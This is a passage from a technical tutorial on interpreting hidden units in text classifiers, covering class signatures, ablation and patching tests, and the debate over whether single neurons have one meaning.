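The worked example helps explain why references from the same class give poor results. If we compare an A text with another A text, every unit's contribution is zero, because the subtraction removes the activity that distinguishes A from B. If we compare the A text with a B text instead, the subtraction removes the activity that the classes share and leaves the contributions of 2.0 and 3.0.

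Part of the advantage may come from another step in the method. Before averaging the scores from different references, the method tests each set of scores by removing the top tokens and measuring the fall in probability, then discards the sets that do badly. Han and colleagues use almost the same test for the final evaluation, so this step probably favours their method over its competitors. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference between references from the same class and from another class. Summing the terms over tokens and texts instead of over units would rank the units, but Han and colleagues did not test such a ranking.

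Their comparison also shows that a score computed for a particular class can depend very little on that class. They ranked each text's tokens for two different classes, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. For one version of relevance propagation, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.96 on the four datasets, so it highlighted nearly the same tokens for both classes. For another version it was between 0.06 and 0.34, and for *Contrast-CAT* it was below 0.05. The same check works for hidden units. If a relevance method ranks them nearly the same way for A and B on the same texts, its scores reveal little about what separates the two classes.

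## Testing a signature by removing its units

A contribution calculated from the head's weights predicts how the gap between two class scores would change if a unit's activation changed. Ablation tests such predictions by overwriting the activations of chosen units while the model runs. It also works in earlier layers, where no simple formula gives a unit's contribution. For the signature of class A, the test has five steps:

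1. Compute the signature on one set of texts and hold back other texts for the test.
2. Choose a replacement value for each unit, usually zero or the unit's average activation.
3. Run the held-out texts through the model, overwriting the signature's units at the layer and token where the ranking measured them.
4. Compare the change in accuracy on class A with the change on the other classes.
5. Repeat the test with several random sets of units from the same layer.

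If class A depends on its signature, removing the signature's units should lower accuracy more on A than on the other classes, and more than removing random units does. Accuracy on another class can also rise, because texts no longer classified as A must be assigned to another class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports both patterns for an audio model. On emotional speech, switching off class-specific units lowered accuracy for anger and happiness and changed the other classes only slightly, while switching off random units had small, scattered effects. On music, switching off class-specific units improved accuracy for country and pop, while switching off random units made no difference.

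### Removals in the worked example

In the four-unit example, the gap between the scores for A and B is 0.5 times u2 minus 1.2 times u3, and a positive gap means class A. Overwriting units changes it as follows:

| Change | Gap on A texts | Gap on B texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| u1 and u4 set to zero | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| u2 set to zero | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| u3 set to zero | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| u3 set to its mean, 1.75 | −1.1 | −3.1 |

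Removing class A's signature, {u1, u4}, changes nothing, as expected from the weights. The classifier also seems not to need u3, the largest contributor to the difference between the classes, since it still labels every text correctly with u3 set to zero. Setting u2 to zero, however, moves every A text into class B. Removing the unit with the largest contribution therefore doesn't necessarily change the labels.

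One reason is that low activation of u3 indicates A, so setting it to zero makes an A text look even more like A. For B, the gap shrinks from −4.6 to −1.0 but keeps its sign, so accuracy does not change. An ablation test should therefore also record the gap or the probability of the correct class.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting u3 to its mean over both classes moves it towards its usual level on B and changes the classification of every A text. The choice makes no difference for u2, because its mean is zero.

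Zeroing can also make a nearly constant unit look essential to one class. Suppose u1 has a weight difference of 0.1 and the head's constants favour B by 0.9. The gaps are then 0.40 on A and −4.59 on B, almost the same as before. Setting u1 to zero lowers them to −0.50 and −5.50, so accuracy on A drops from 100% to zero while accuracy on B stays at 100%. The effect looks perfectly class-specific, although u1 hardly distinguishes the classes. Setting u1 to its mean of 9.05 instead changes each gap by less than 0.01.

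In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider replacing a unit's activation with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. The mean should be computed over equal numbers of texts from each class, because a mean computed on class A texts alone would leave the activation on typical A texts almost unchanged.

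### Random units of the same size

Random units are a fair comparison only if removing them changes the model's internal vector about as much as removing the signature's units does. On an A text, zeroing u1 and u4 moves the vector by √(9² + 4²), or about 9.8, while zeroing u2 and u3 moves it by only 2.1. Ranking by magnitude selects the units that move the vector furthest when zeroed, so removing an equal number of random units nearly always changes it less. This difference matters most in earlier layers, where a large change can disturb the normalisation and everything computed after it.

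Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a control for this problem. They removed whole blocks from image classifiers by replacing each block's output with its mean. For comparison, they made a change of the same length at the same place, but shuffled it across the coordinates so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount, and the 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did.

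The same control should work for a signature. For each text, an experimenter can record how much the ablation changes each unit and apply the same amounts to randomly chosen units. If the signature contains outliers, this is probably the only way to match the size of the change, because no random set of units has comparable activations. Shuffling the changes can push units with normally small activations to extreme values, so Kousar and Zia also ran a version that kept each change on its original unit and randomly flipped its sign.

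Even a unit that passes this test may have nothing to do with a particular class. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter language model whose removal raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from single digits to tens of thousands. A model damaged this way would fail on both business and sport, so the test needs to check the effect on other classes as well as compare against removing random units.

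### Zeroing the most active units of a class

Haider and colleagues ran the most direct test of rankings by summed magnitude. They used fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and prompted Llama-3.2-3B with a few labelled examples instead of fine-tuning it. The five datasets were IMDB and SST2 (positive and negative film reviews), AG News (four news topics), Emotions (six emotions) and DBPedia-14 (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry). For each class, they ranked the coordinates of the layer just before the output by average magnitude and set the top ones to zero. They did this at the CLS token in BERT and the last token in GPT-2 and Llama.

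The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, first on the target class and then on the others:

| Model | Units zeroed | AG News | Emotions | DBPedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50% | −27.1 / +1.2 | −29.1 / +1.3 | −2.8 / 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | 50% | −87.1 / −15.5 | −73.5 / −10.3 | −81.0 / −15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | −93.4 / −66.0 | −79.5 / −69.6 | −99.2 / −91.2 |

(The paper gives the same GPT-2 result for Emotions elsewhere with 30% as the share of units, so one of the two percentages is probably wrong.)

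The damage was specific to the target class in BERT, mostly specific in GPT-2 and largely general in Llama. These results don't test a compact signature, because half of BERT's units is 384 coordinates and 30% of Llama's is about 920. The Llama results also don't come from a fine-tuned classifier. Haider and colleagues kept only texts that Llama had classified correctly, so its accuracy on AG News and DBPedia-14 started at 100% and could only fall.

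Measuring only accuracy would miss much of the effect on BERT. On DBPedia-14, accuracy on the target class fell by only 2.8 points, but the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.99 to about 0.2. Accuracy can stay high because, with 14 classes, a probability of 0.2 can still be the highest.

On IMDB, zeroing one class's units in GPT-2 reduced accuracy on that class from 96.5% to 3% and raised accuracy on the second from 94% to 99%, because the model now assigned nearly every review to the second class. A constant shift in the gap, as with u1, could cause this without removing any information about sentiment. Zeroing the second class's units shifted predictions the other way, lowering accuracy on that class by 62 points. Units common to both signatures can't explain shifts in opposite directions, so the units that differ must matter.

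Haider and colleagues chose to rank units by magnitude because removing the units this ranking selected lowered accuracy the most. When they zeroed 30% of GPT-2's units on Emotions, accuracy on the target class fell by 73.5 points when units were ranked by magnitude, 52.4 by differences between class means, and 5.2 by probe weights. This comparison favours magnitude because zeroing the most active units also changes the activations the most. A control that matched the size of this change would show how much of the 73.5-point drop reflects what those units encode.

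The result also depends on the layer. In layer 12 of GPT-2, zeroing the top 20% of units for an emotion lowered performance by 57 points on that emotion and 6 on the others. In layer 3, it lowered performance by about 72 points on that emotion and 84 on the others, so the procedure no longer picked out units specific to the class.

### Overlapping signatures and activation ranges

GPT-2's two IMDB signatures overlap by more than 60%. This figure appears to be the share of units they have in common, though it would exceed chance even as a Jaccard overlap. Haider and colleagues also use "overlap" for how far a single unit's activations on two classes coincide. On AG News, this second kind of overlap was below 25% in about 52% of comparisons for BERT but in only 23% for GPT-2. A unit can therefore belong to both signatures and still separate the classes. Coordinates 480 and 675 of GPT-2 are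 both in the top 5% for all four news topics. The activations of 480 differ partly by topic, while those of 675 coincide completely and those of u1 nearly do.

This led Haider and colleagues to zero a unit only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target class. If u2 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on class A, the range is 0.5 to 3.5, so the method zeroes u2 on A texts and leaves it at −2 on B texts. For u1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the range is 8.5 to 9.5, which includes its activations on both classes, so the method zeroes u1 on both.

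On AG News, using ranges reduced GPT-2's loss on the other classes from 15.5 to 6.3 points and barely changed its loss on the target class, which went from 87.1 to 84.9 points. In Llama, the loss on the other classes fell from 66.0 to 48.4 points. However, GPT-2's average probability for the correct label on the other classes fell more with ranges (0.22) than without them (0.16).

Some of the improvement follows from the method's definition, because when a unit separates the classes, masking the range for one class doesn't affect the other. Range masking is useful for suppressing one class, but its precision partly reflects how selective the unit is and doesn't show that the model needs the unit.

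### Smaller sets of very active units

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tested a much smaller set of neurons in a language model. It measures a neuron's impact on a text by the magnitude of its output, which is close to the score behind a class signature, and selects the neurons with the highest impact in each layer. Switching off these neurons, 0.12% of the total, lowered performance by 23.5%.

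In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), zeroing the top 1% of neurons by average activation reduced performance on medical tasks by 20%, and zeroing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%. Removing neurons that are active on every kind of text could cause similar losses, so these figures alone don't show that the neurons matter specifically to one task. Fine-tuned models lost less performance under ablation than the base models, which suggests that figures from base models may overstate what a fine-tuned classifier would lose.

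### Silencing units in malware and emotion classifiers

Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, removed units from fine-tuned classifiers step by step. Four models sorted sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, into normal activity and four kinds of malware. They ranked the CLS coordinates of all layers by probe weight and set a growing share to zero. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (how many texts given a label deserve it) and recall (how many deserving texts get it):

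| Model | None | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.575 | 0.482 | 0.147 |
| BigBird | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.581 | 0.246 | 0.079 |
| DistilBERT | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| Longformer | 0.852 | 0.871 | 0.768 | 0.535 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Setting the highest-ranked 30% of BERT's coordinates to zero did not lower its score. BigBird's improvement at 10% may not be real, because the paper elsewhere gives its baseline as 0.831. DistilBERT's score stayed exactly the same up to 50%, but in another of the paper's experiments the probe gave zero weight to every DistilBERT unit. If that also happened here, the ranking of its units was arbitrary.

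A second test silenced the units ranked highest for one class by setting them to zero. In BigBird, silencing the top 40% for a malware family called TheTick reduced that family's F1 to zero without noticeably harming the other classes. Silencing more units harmed the other classes too, and the overall score had dropped to 0.034 by the end of the sweep. Sensitivity also varied between classes within one model. In BERT, F1 for TheTick ended at zero when its units were silenced, while F1 for normal activity ended at 0.923 when the units for that class were silenced.

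A BERT model that recognises six emotions gave similar results. Silencing 60% of its units, chosen by the overall ranking, cut F1 from 0.860 to 0.300. In one run, silencing one emotion's units raised F1 to 0.882, but this was the highest of several runs on a small set of texts, so the gain may be noise.

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues conclude that the models spread information about the task over broad, overlapping sets of units. The slow decline fits this conclusion, but a poor ranking would also produce one. Probe weights tend to favour units with small activations, and zeroing those units changes little. The paper reports no comparison with random units, which would help tell the two explanations apart. If zeroing random units did equal damage at 50%, the ranking would not have identified especially important units.

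### Patching, and the difference between necessary and sufficient

Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the value it takes on another text. Patching u2 in an A text means running a B text through the model, saving u2's activation, and then running the A text with that value in place of u2's own. This avoids an artificial value such as zero and changes only what differs between the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as two sentences identical except for a landmark.

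Patching values from a B text into an A text tests whether the A text's own values are *necessary* for the label A, and patching the A text's values into a B text tests whether they are *sufficient* to produce that label.

In the worked example, giving an A text B's value of u2 changes the gap from 0.4 to −1.6, and giving it B's value of u3 changes the gap to −2.6. Either patch flips the label, so both units are necessary. Giving a B text A's value of u2 raises the gap from −4.6 to only −2.6, and giving it A's value of u3 raises the gap to only −1.6, so the label stays B. Patching both units raises the gap to 0.4 and flips the label, so they are sufficient together but not alone.

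A unit can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose units p and q equal 1 on A and 0 on B, and the gap is 2p + 2q − 1. On an A text the gap is 3, and removing either unit leaves it at 1, so neither is necessary. On a B text the gap is −1, and inserting either unit raises it to 1, so each is sufficient. An ablation test that removed one unit at a time would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two situations to AND and OR gates in a logic circuit.

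### Detecting AI-written text in frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, applied both kinds of test to the same units. They ran human and AI-written texts through BERT without fine-tuning it and joined the CLS vectors of all 12 layers into one list of 9,216 coordinates. A linear probe trained on this list detected the output of six text generators with 90.5% to 98.8% accuracy. A second probe, strongly penalized for using many coordinates, selected fewer than 1% of them. For each generator, between 45 and 62 coordinates were selected consistently across different splits of the data.

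They then patched the selected coordinates between texts from the same domain, such as news or book extracts. Patching values from AI texts into human texts changed the first probe's classification of 1.07% to 8.15% of the human texts, depending on the generator, which was 10 to 16 times the rate for the same number of random coordinates. Patching human values into AI texts changed the classification of 0.65% to 5.74%, or 7 to 12 times the random rate. But replacing the same coordinates with their means reduced accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere.

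Blicharz and Grunwald describe the selected units as sufficient to drive the detector and the signal as easy to inject but hard to erase. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because the patches leave the classification of more than 91% of human texts unchanged. A new probe trained only on the consistently selected coordinates gives better support, with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy. This shows that those few units contain enough information for the task, but not that the original probe relies on them.

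Part of the difference between the patching and ablation results also comes from the methods themselves. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a unit's mean lies halfway between its two class averages, so replacing the unit's value with the mean moves the score, on average, only half as far as replacing it with the other class's value. The flip rates also count changes in only one direction, whereas corrected errors can offset new ones in the accuracy figure.

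The set-up also favours redundancy because each layer adds to the running vector it receives, so the list of 9,216 coordinates repeats much of the same information up to 12 times. The head of a fine-tuned classifier uses only the last layer. The edits changed the probe's input but did not pass through BERT's later layers, so the experiment shows how a linear probe depends on its inputs, not how removing a unit would affect BERT itself.

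### Redundancy and self-repair

When units are redundant, removing one may not change the label even though the model normally uses it. If u2 had an exact duplicate with the same weight, the gap on A texts would be 1.4. Removing one copy would leave a gap of 0.4, and removing both would leave −0.6, so the label would flip only if both were removed. Kousar and Zia found a strong effect of this kind in MambaVision, where removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the combined total from removing each block alone.

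We should therefore remove a signature's units in growing groups as well as one at a time. The opposite test, which keeps the signature and replaces all other units with their means, is also useful. If we keep only u1 and u4 in the worked example, the gap is −2.1 on every text and the classifier always predicts B. If we keep only u2 and u3, nothing changes.

In earlier layers, the rest of the network can also compensate for a removal, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active only when another head fails. In one study they cite, such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of what the removed part normally did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main components first and then looking for weak ones that have become important. Self-repair can't occur when units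 are removed from the vector that a classification head uses directly, because no attention or MLP blocks come after it. A small effect there indicates duplicated information, a wide margin between the scores, or a unit that doesn't matter.

### Internal states that no text produces

An ablated model may also fail because its activation vector is unlike any it processed in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore its direction, but otherwise it can activate pathways that the model does not normally use, and the output may still seem to confirm the hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right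 reason.

Zeroing is especially prone to this problem. It also changes different texts by different amounts, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares to doses of a drug. Zeroing u3 changes it by 0.5 on A texts and 3.0 on B texts, so the damage to the two classes is not directly comparable.

Mean replacement does not always solve the problem. When Haider and colleagues replaced 30% of Llama's units with their averages on Wikipedia text, performance on the other AG News classes fell by about 38 points, compared with 66 for zeroing. But perplexity rose by 21 to 23 points, compared with only about 6 for zeroing, so the model's general ability to predict text suffered more.

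Patching uses real activations, but it can combine them in ways that never occur. In the worked example, u2 is −2 only when u3 is 3.0, so patching B's value of u2 into an A text creates a combination that no text produces. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of method and measure could change which parts of a model seemed important. Testing a class signature with both mean replacement and patching therefore makes sense, and an effect is more trustworthy if it appears in both and exceeds the effect of random changes of the same size.

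## What a highly ranked unit responds to

A class signature is a list of unit index numbers, which don't show what activates each unit. Even if unit 312 ranks first for business, and removing it makes the model assign business items to other classes, the unit could be responding to company names, percentages, or the dateline at the top of an agency report. To find out, researchers read the texts that activate the unit most, propose a description, and check whether it predicts the unit's activation on new texts.

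### Finding and testing a description

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, automated this for MLP neurons in three decoders with two to eight billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run chat logs and web pages through the model and keep the passages that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these passages to GPT-4o, with the activating words marked, and ask what sets the neuron off.
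3. Split the answers into single conditions, such as "activates on the names of towns", and group similar conditions.
4. Take the most typical condition in each group as a first description and score it on other passages.
5. Let GPT-4o write eight new versions in light of the earlier scores, keep the best one, and repeat up to five times.

To score a description, another language model reads it along with a passage and predicts the neuron's activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The final averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the predictions account for, here 15% to 44%. Rewriting the descriptions raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10, but choosing the best of up to 40 versions raises a score somewhat by luck alone unless the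 final scoring uses new texts.

Liu and colleagues treat each group of conditions as a separate meaning. They found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. These counts depend heavily on how the conditions are grouped. One Llama neuron activates on American university towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, and an earlier method described it roughly that way. *NeuronScope* gives it three meanings, which most people would probably call one meaning at three levels of detail: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world.

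A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well one could do with no description at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) therefore subtracts a baseline:

lift = average score with the description − average score of an uninformative guess

In the paper's own test, a judge uses a unit's description to rank new texts with low, medium and high activation. The paper applies this test to the learned features of sparse autoencoders, but it works for any unit. In a simpler version with two texts, guessing is right half the time, so a description that gives the right order 80% of the time has a lift of 0.3.

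Some measures don't distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. Oikarinen et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept occurs, and many common measures gave the same score as before. A measure that only checks whether a unit's top texts fit the description is too lenient, because "contains a noun" would get full marks for nearly every unit.

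Random guessing is too weak a baseline for judging descriptions of the units in a class signature. A unit that separates business from sport is more active on business items, so the description "business news" already predicts much of its behaviour. Suppose that, given two texts, this description correctly predicts which one activates the unit more in 75% of cases, and "monetary policy" does so in 80%. The more specific description is then 30 percentage points better than guessing, but only 5 points better than "business news".

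### Labelling the units of a news classifier

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, tried to label every unit in one layer of a text classifier. The classifier sorts AG News items into world, sports, business, and science and technology with 90% accuracy. It is an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, not a fine-tuned language model. Its last hidden layer has 64 units and sets negative values to zero, so its axes are not arbitrary.

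For each unit, the researchers collected the test items that brought it to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that left it at or below 20%. They looked for words typical of the first group and uncommon in the second, matched these to nouns in the dictionary database WordNet, and used those nouns as the unit's label. Eleven units either never activated or produced no usable nouns.

For each of the other 53 units, GPT-4 then wrote 20 target sentences, which contained the label's concepts, and 20 sentences without them. A label passed if at least eight of ten target sentences brought the unit above 80% of its maximum activation. Thirty-one labels passed, and 25 of those passed again on the remaining ten. For 23 of the 25, activations were significantly higher on the target sentences than on the others.

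The significance figures may be unreliable. For 20 units, the test statistic is −3.78, the most extreme value possible with ten sentences in each group, which would mean every target sentence activated the unit more than every non-target sentence did. But unit 1 reached the threshold on one of the ten non-target sentences and missed it on two of the ten target sentences, so the two results can't both be right. The pass rates are easier to trust, though each is based on only ten sentences.

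The labels follow the four classes closely. Seven of the 25 units have the label "Iraq, Baghdad, Gaza Strip" in some order, seven have labels about leagues, games and other activities, six have labels about software, and two have labels about space. The other three have the label "company, institution". AG News dates from the years of the Iraq war, so a unit that responds to any world news would probably also get the label "Iraq". Testing a unit with that label on world news from elsewhere, such as an election in Brazil, would help show whether it responds to world news in general or only to the places in its label.

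The business labels did worst. The three units with these labels passed the threshold on 30% to 40% of the non-target sentences, and two of them were the units that showed no significant difference. "Company" and "institution" may be too vague to describe what those units respond to.

Das and colleagues conclude that the concepts activate the units and thereby influence the network's output. Their experiment supports the claim about activation for some units. It doesn't test whether the output is influenced, because it doesn't use the output weights or change any unit's activation.

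### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The items that bring a unit close to its maximum may be responsible for only a small part of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in the image classifier ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much this changed the model's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. (A unit here is a channel, which detects the same pattern all over the image.) They then ordered the images by the unit's activation:

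| Images with the highest activation | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top images matter more than the average image, but a description based on the top 100 leaves 98.5% of the effect unexamined. A unit can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Unit 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Unit 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different levels, so "birds" would still be a fair description of it.

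Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. For unit 136, this could look like

activation ≈ w₁ × P(snow) + w₂ × P(dog)

where P is the probability that the image shows the concept and w₁ is larger than w₂.

This matters even more for a ranking by summed magnitude. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on two business texts and 3 on the other 98. Its total is 314, of which the two strongest texts contribute only 20. A description based on those two texts would not describe what put the unit in the signature. A better sample includes texts from every level of activation, much as Haider and colleagues use activation ranges to treat only some of a unit's values as belonging to a class.

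### Positive and negative activations of gated neurons

In a gated MLP, a single neuron can also respond to different things depending on its sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, write the activation as a product of two numbers, the gate g and the input i:

activation = Swish(g) × i, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Swish(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28. With g = 3 and i = 2, the activation is 5.7. Changing i to −2 makes it −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. A negative gate can also produce a positive activation, such as 2.7 when g = −1 and i = −10.

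The gate and input can have four combinations of signs, two of which give a positive activation. *GLUScope* collects the strongest examples for each combination separately. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens and looked at a neuron in the last layer whose output vector corresponds to the word "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate was positive and its input negative. The strongest of these examples mostly came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's connection with "again" appeared when the gate and input were both negative, which happened in 17.3% of cases. Those examples included the word "once", where "again" is a likely next word. They found no clear pattern for the other two combinations.

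A list of the top positive activations would have missed this, because the uninterpretable examples, where both numbers are positive, have higher activations. A sum of magnitudes mixes all four sign combinations. For a signature made of gated neurons, it therefore makes sense to total positive and negative activations separately, and to check the gate before describing either. BERT's MLP neurons have no gate and can't be strongly negative, so they need only one description.

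### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers have disputed for years whether one description per unit is a realistic goal. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things, from *superposition*, one possible explanation for it. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that few occur at the same time.

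Two units can represent three topics. Suppose a text about interest rates produces the activations (1, 0), a text about football (−0.5, 0.87), and a text about elections (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a topic, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the pair above for that topic, adds the results, and sets negative sums to zero. The interest rate text scores 1 for interest rates and 0 for the other two topics. A text about both interest rates and football produces (0.5, 0.87) and scores only 0.5 for each, so the topics interfere when they occur together.

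In this example, ordering by magnitude ranks the second unit (0.87) above the first (0.5) for both football and elections. The two classes therefore have identical rankings, even though the network separates them perfectly.

Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. If interest rates produce (0.71, 0.71) and football produces (0.71, −0.71), the two topics don't interfere, but both units respond to both topics. A rotation by 45 degrees would give each topic its own unit. No rotation can do this for three topics and two units, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which can learn more features than there are units.

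Some of the evidence that neurons are polysemantic comes from studying the neurons themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a small language model, describes a neuron that is active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of MLP neurons in two larger models into several directions, each linked to a small set of words. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found similar evidence in AlexNet, an early image classifier, where the directions in which activations vary most explained the network better than individual neurons did.

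Researchers still commonly assume that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, as Turner, Wu and Batson do in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). But they don't all mean the same thing by "neuron". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes neurons as rarely interpretable, but it uses the word for any coordinate, including those with no nonlinear function before them. Its claim therefore covers residual-stream coordinates as well as MLP neurons, and there are better reasons to expect the residual-stream coordinates to be mixtures.

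### The case for single neurons

In 2019, Nick Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, an image model seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata's argument is that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, so the network wasn't storing it there.

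The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the essay reports that in 2023 the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

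On this account, most of the remaining cases come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more related inputs as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well think its examples were unrelated.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata acknowledges both and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, until a closer look showed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool did not show this because it only considered the preceding text.

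Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence seems to come from their strong activations.

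Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This approach defines a neuron's meaning by its role, so a neuron can have one meaning even when it responds to texts that look unrelated, provided they trigger the same computation. But they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

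Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Another model used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted its simulated strong activations, which undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo. A model also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

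The simulation result is the more impressive of the two accuracy results. Random text is an easy comparison because it is rarely about tornadoes or Colorado, so even a vague description such as "weather" could do well. A description of a unit in the business signature would have to distinguish business items that activate the unit from those that don't.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. The fixed vector v_u that a neuron adds might have one meaning even if the texts that activate the neuron look unrelated.

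They read the vectors with the J-lens, which turns an internal vector into scores for words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it measures how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, averaged over many token positions. They also note that very noisy values at some positions corrupt the average, so its readings can be wrong.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases its negative activations add "John", so the sign of an activation matters. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

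In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the finding that neurons activate on unrelated texts, because it measures what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. A neuron that adds "John" in both software and scripture passages would still look polysemantic to someone who read only its top passages.

### Objections from scale and distributed computation

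Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have no router and every token passes through all the neurons. For each model, the study looked for the smallest share of neurons that would keep the increase in loss within 2.9%.

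Larger models needed a smaller share. Within the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number they needed for each token went up in every dense family:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
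| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also omits the shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router selects. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert's neurons untouched. If those neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

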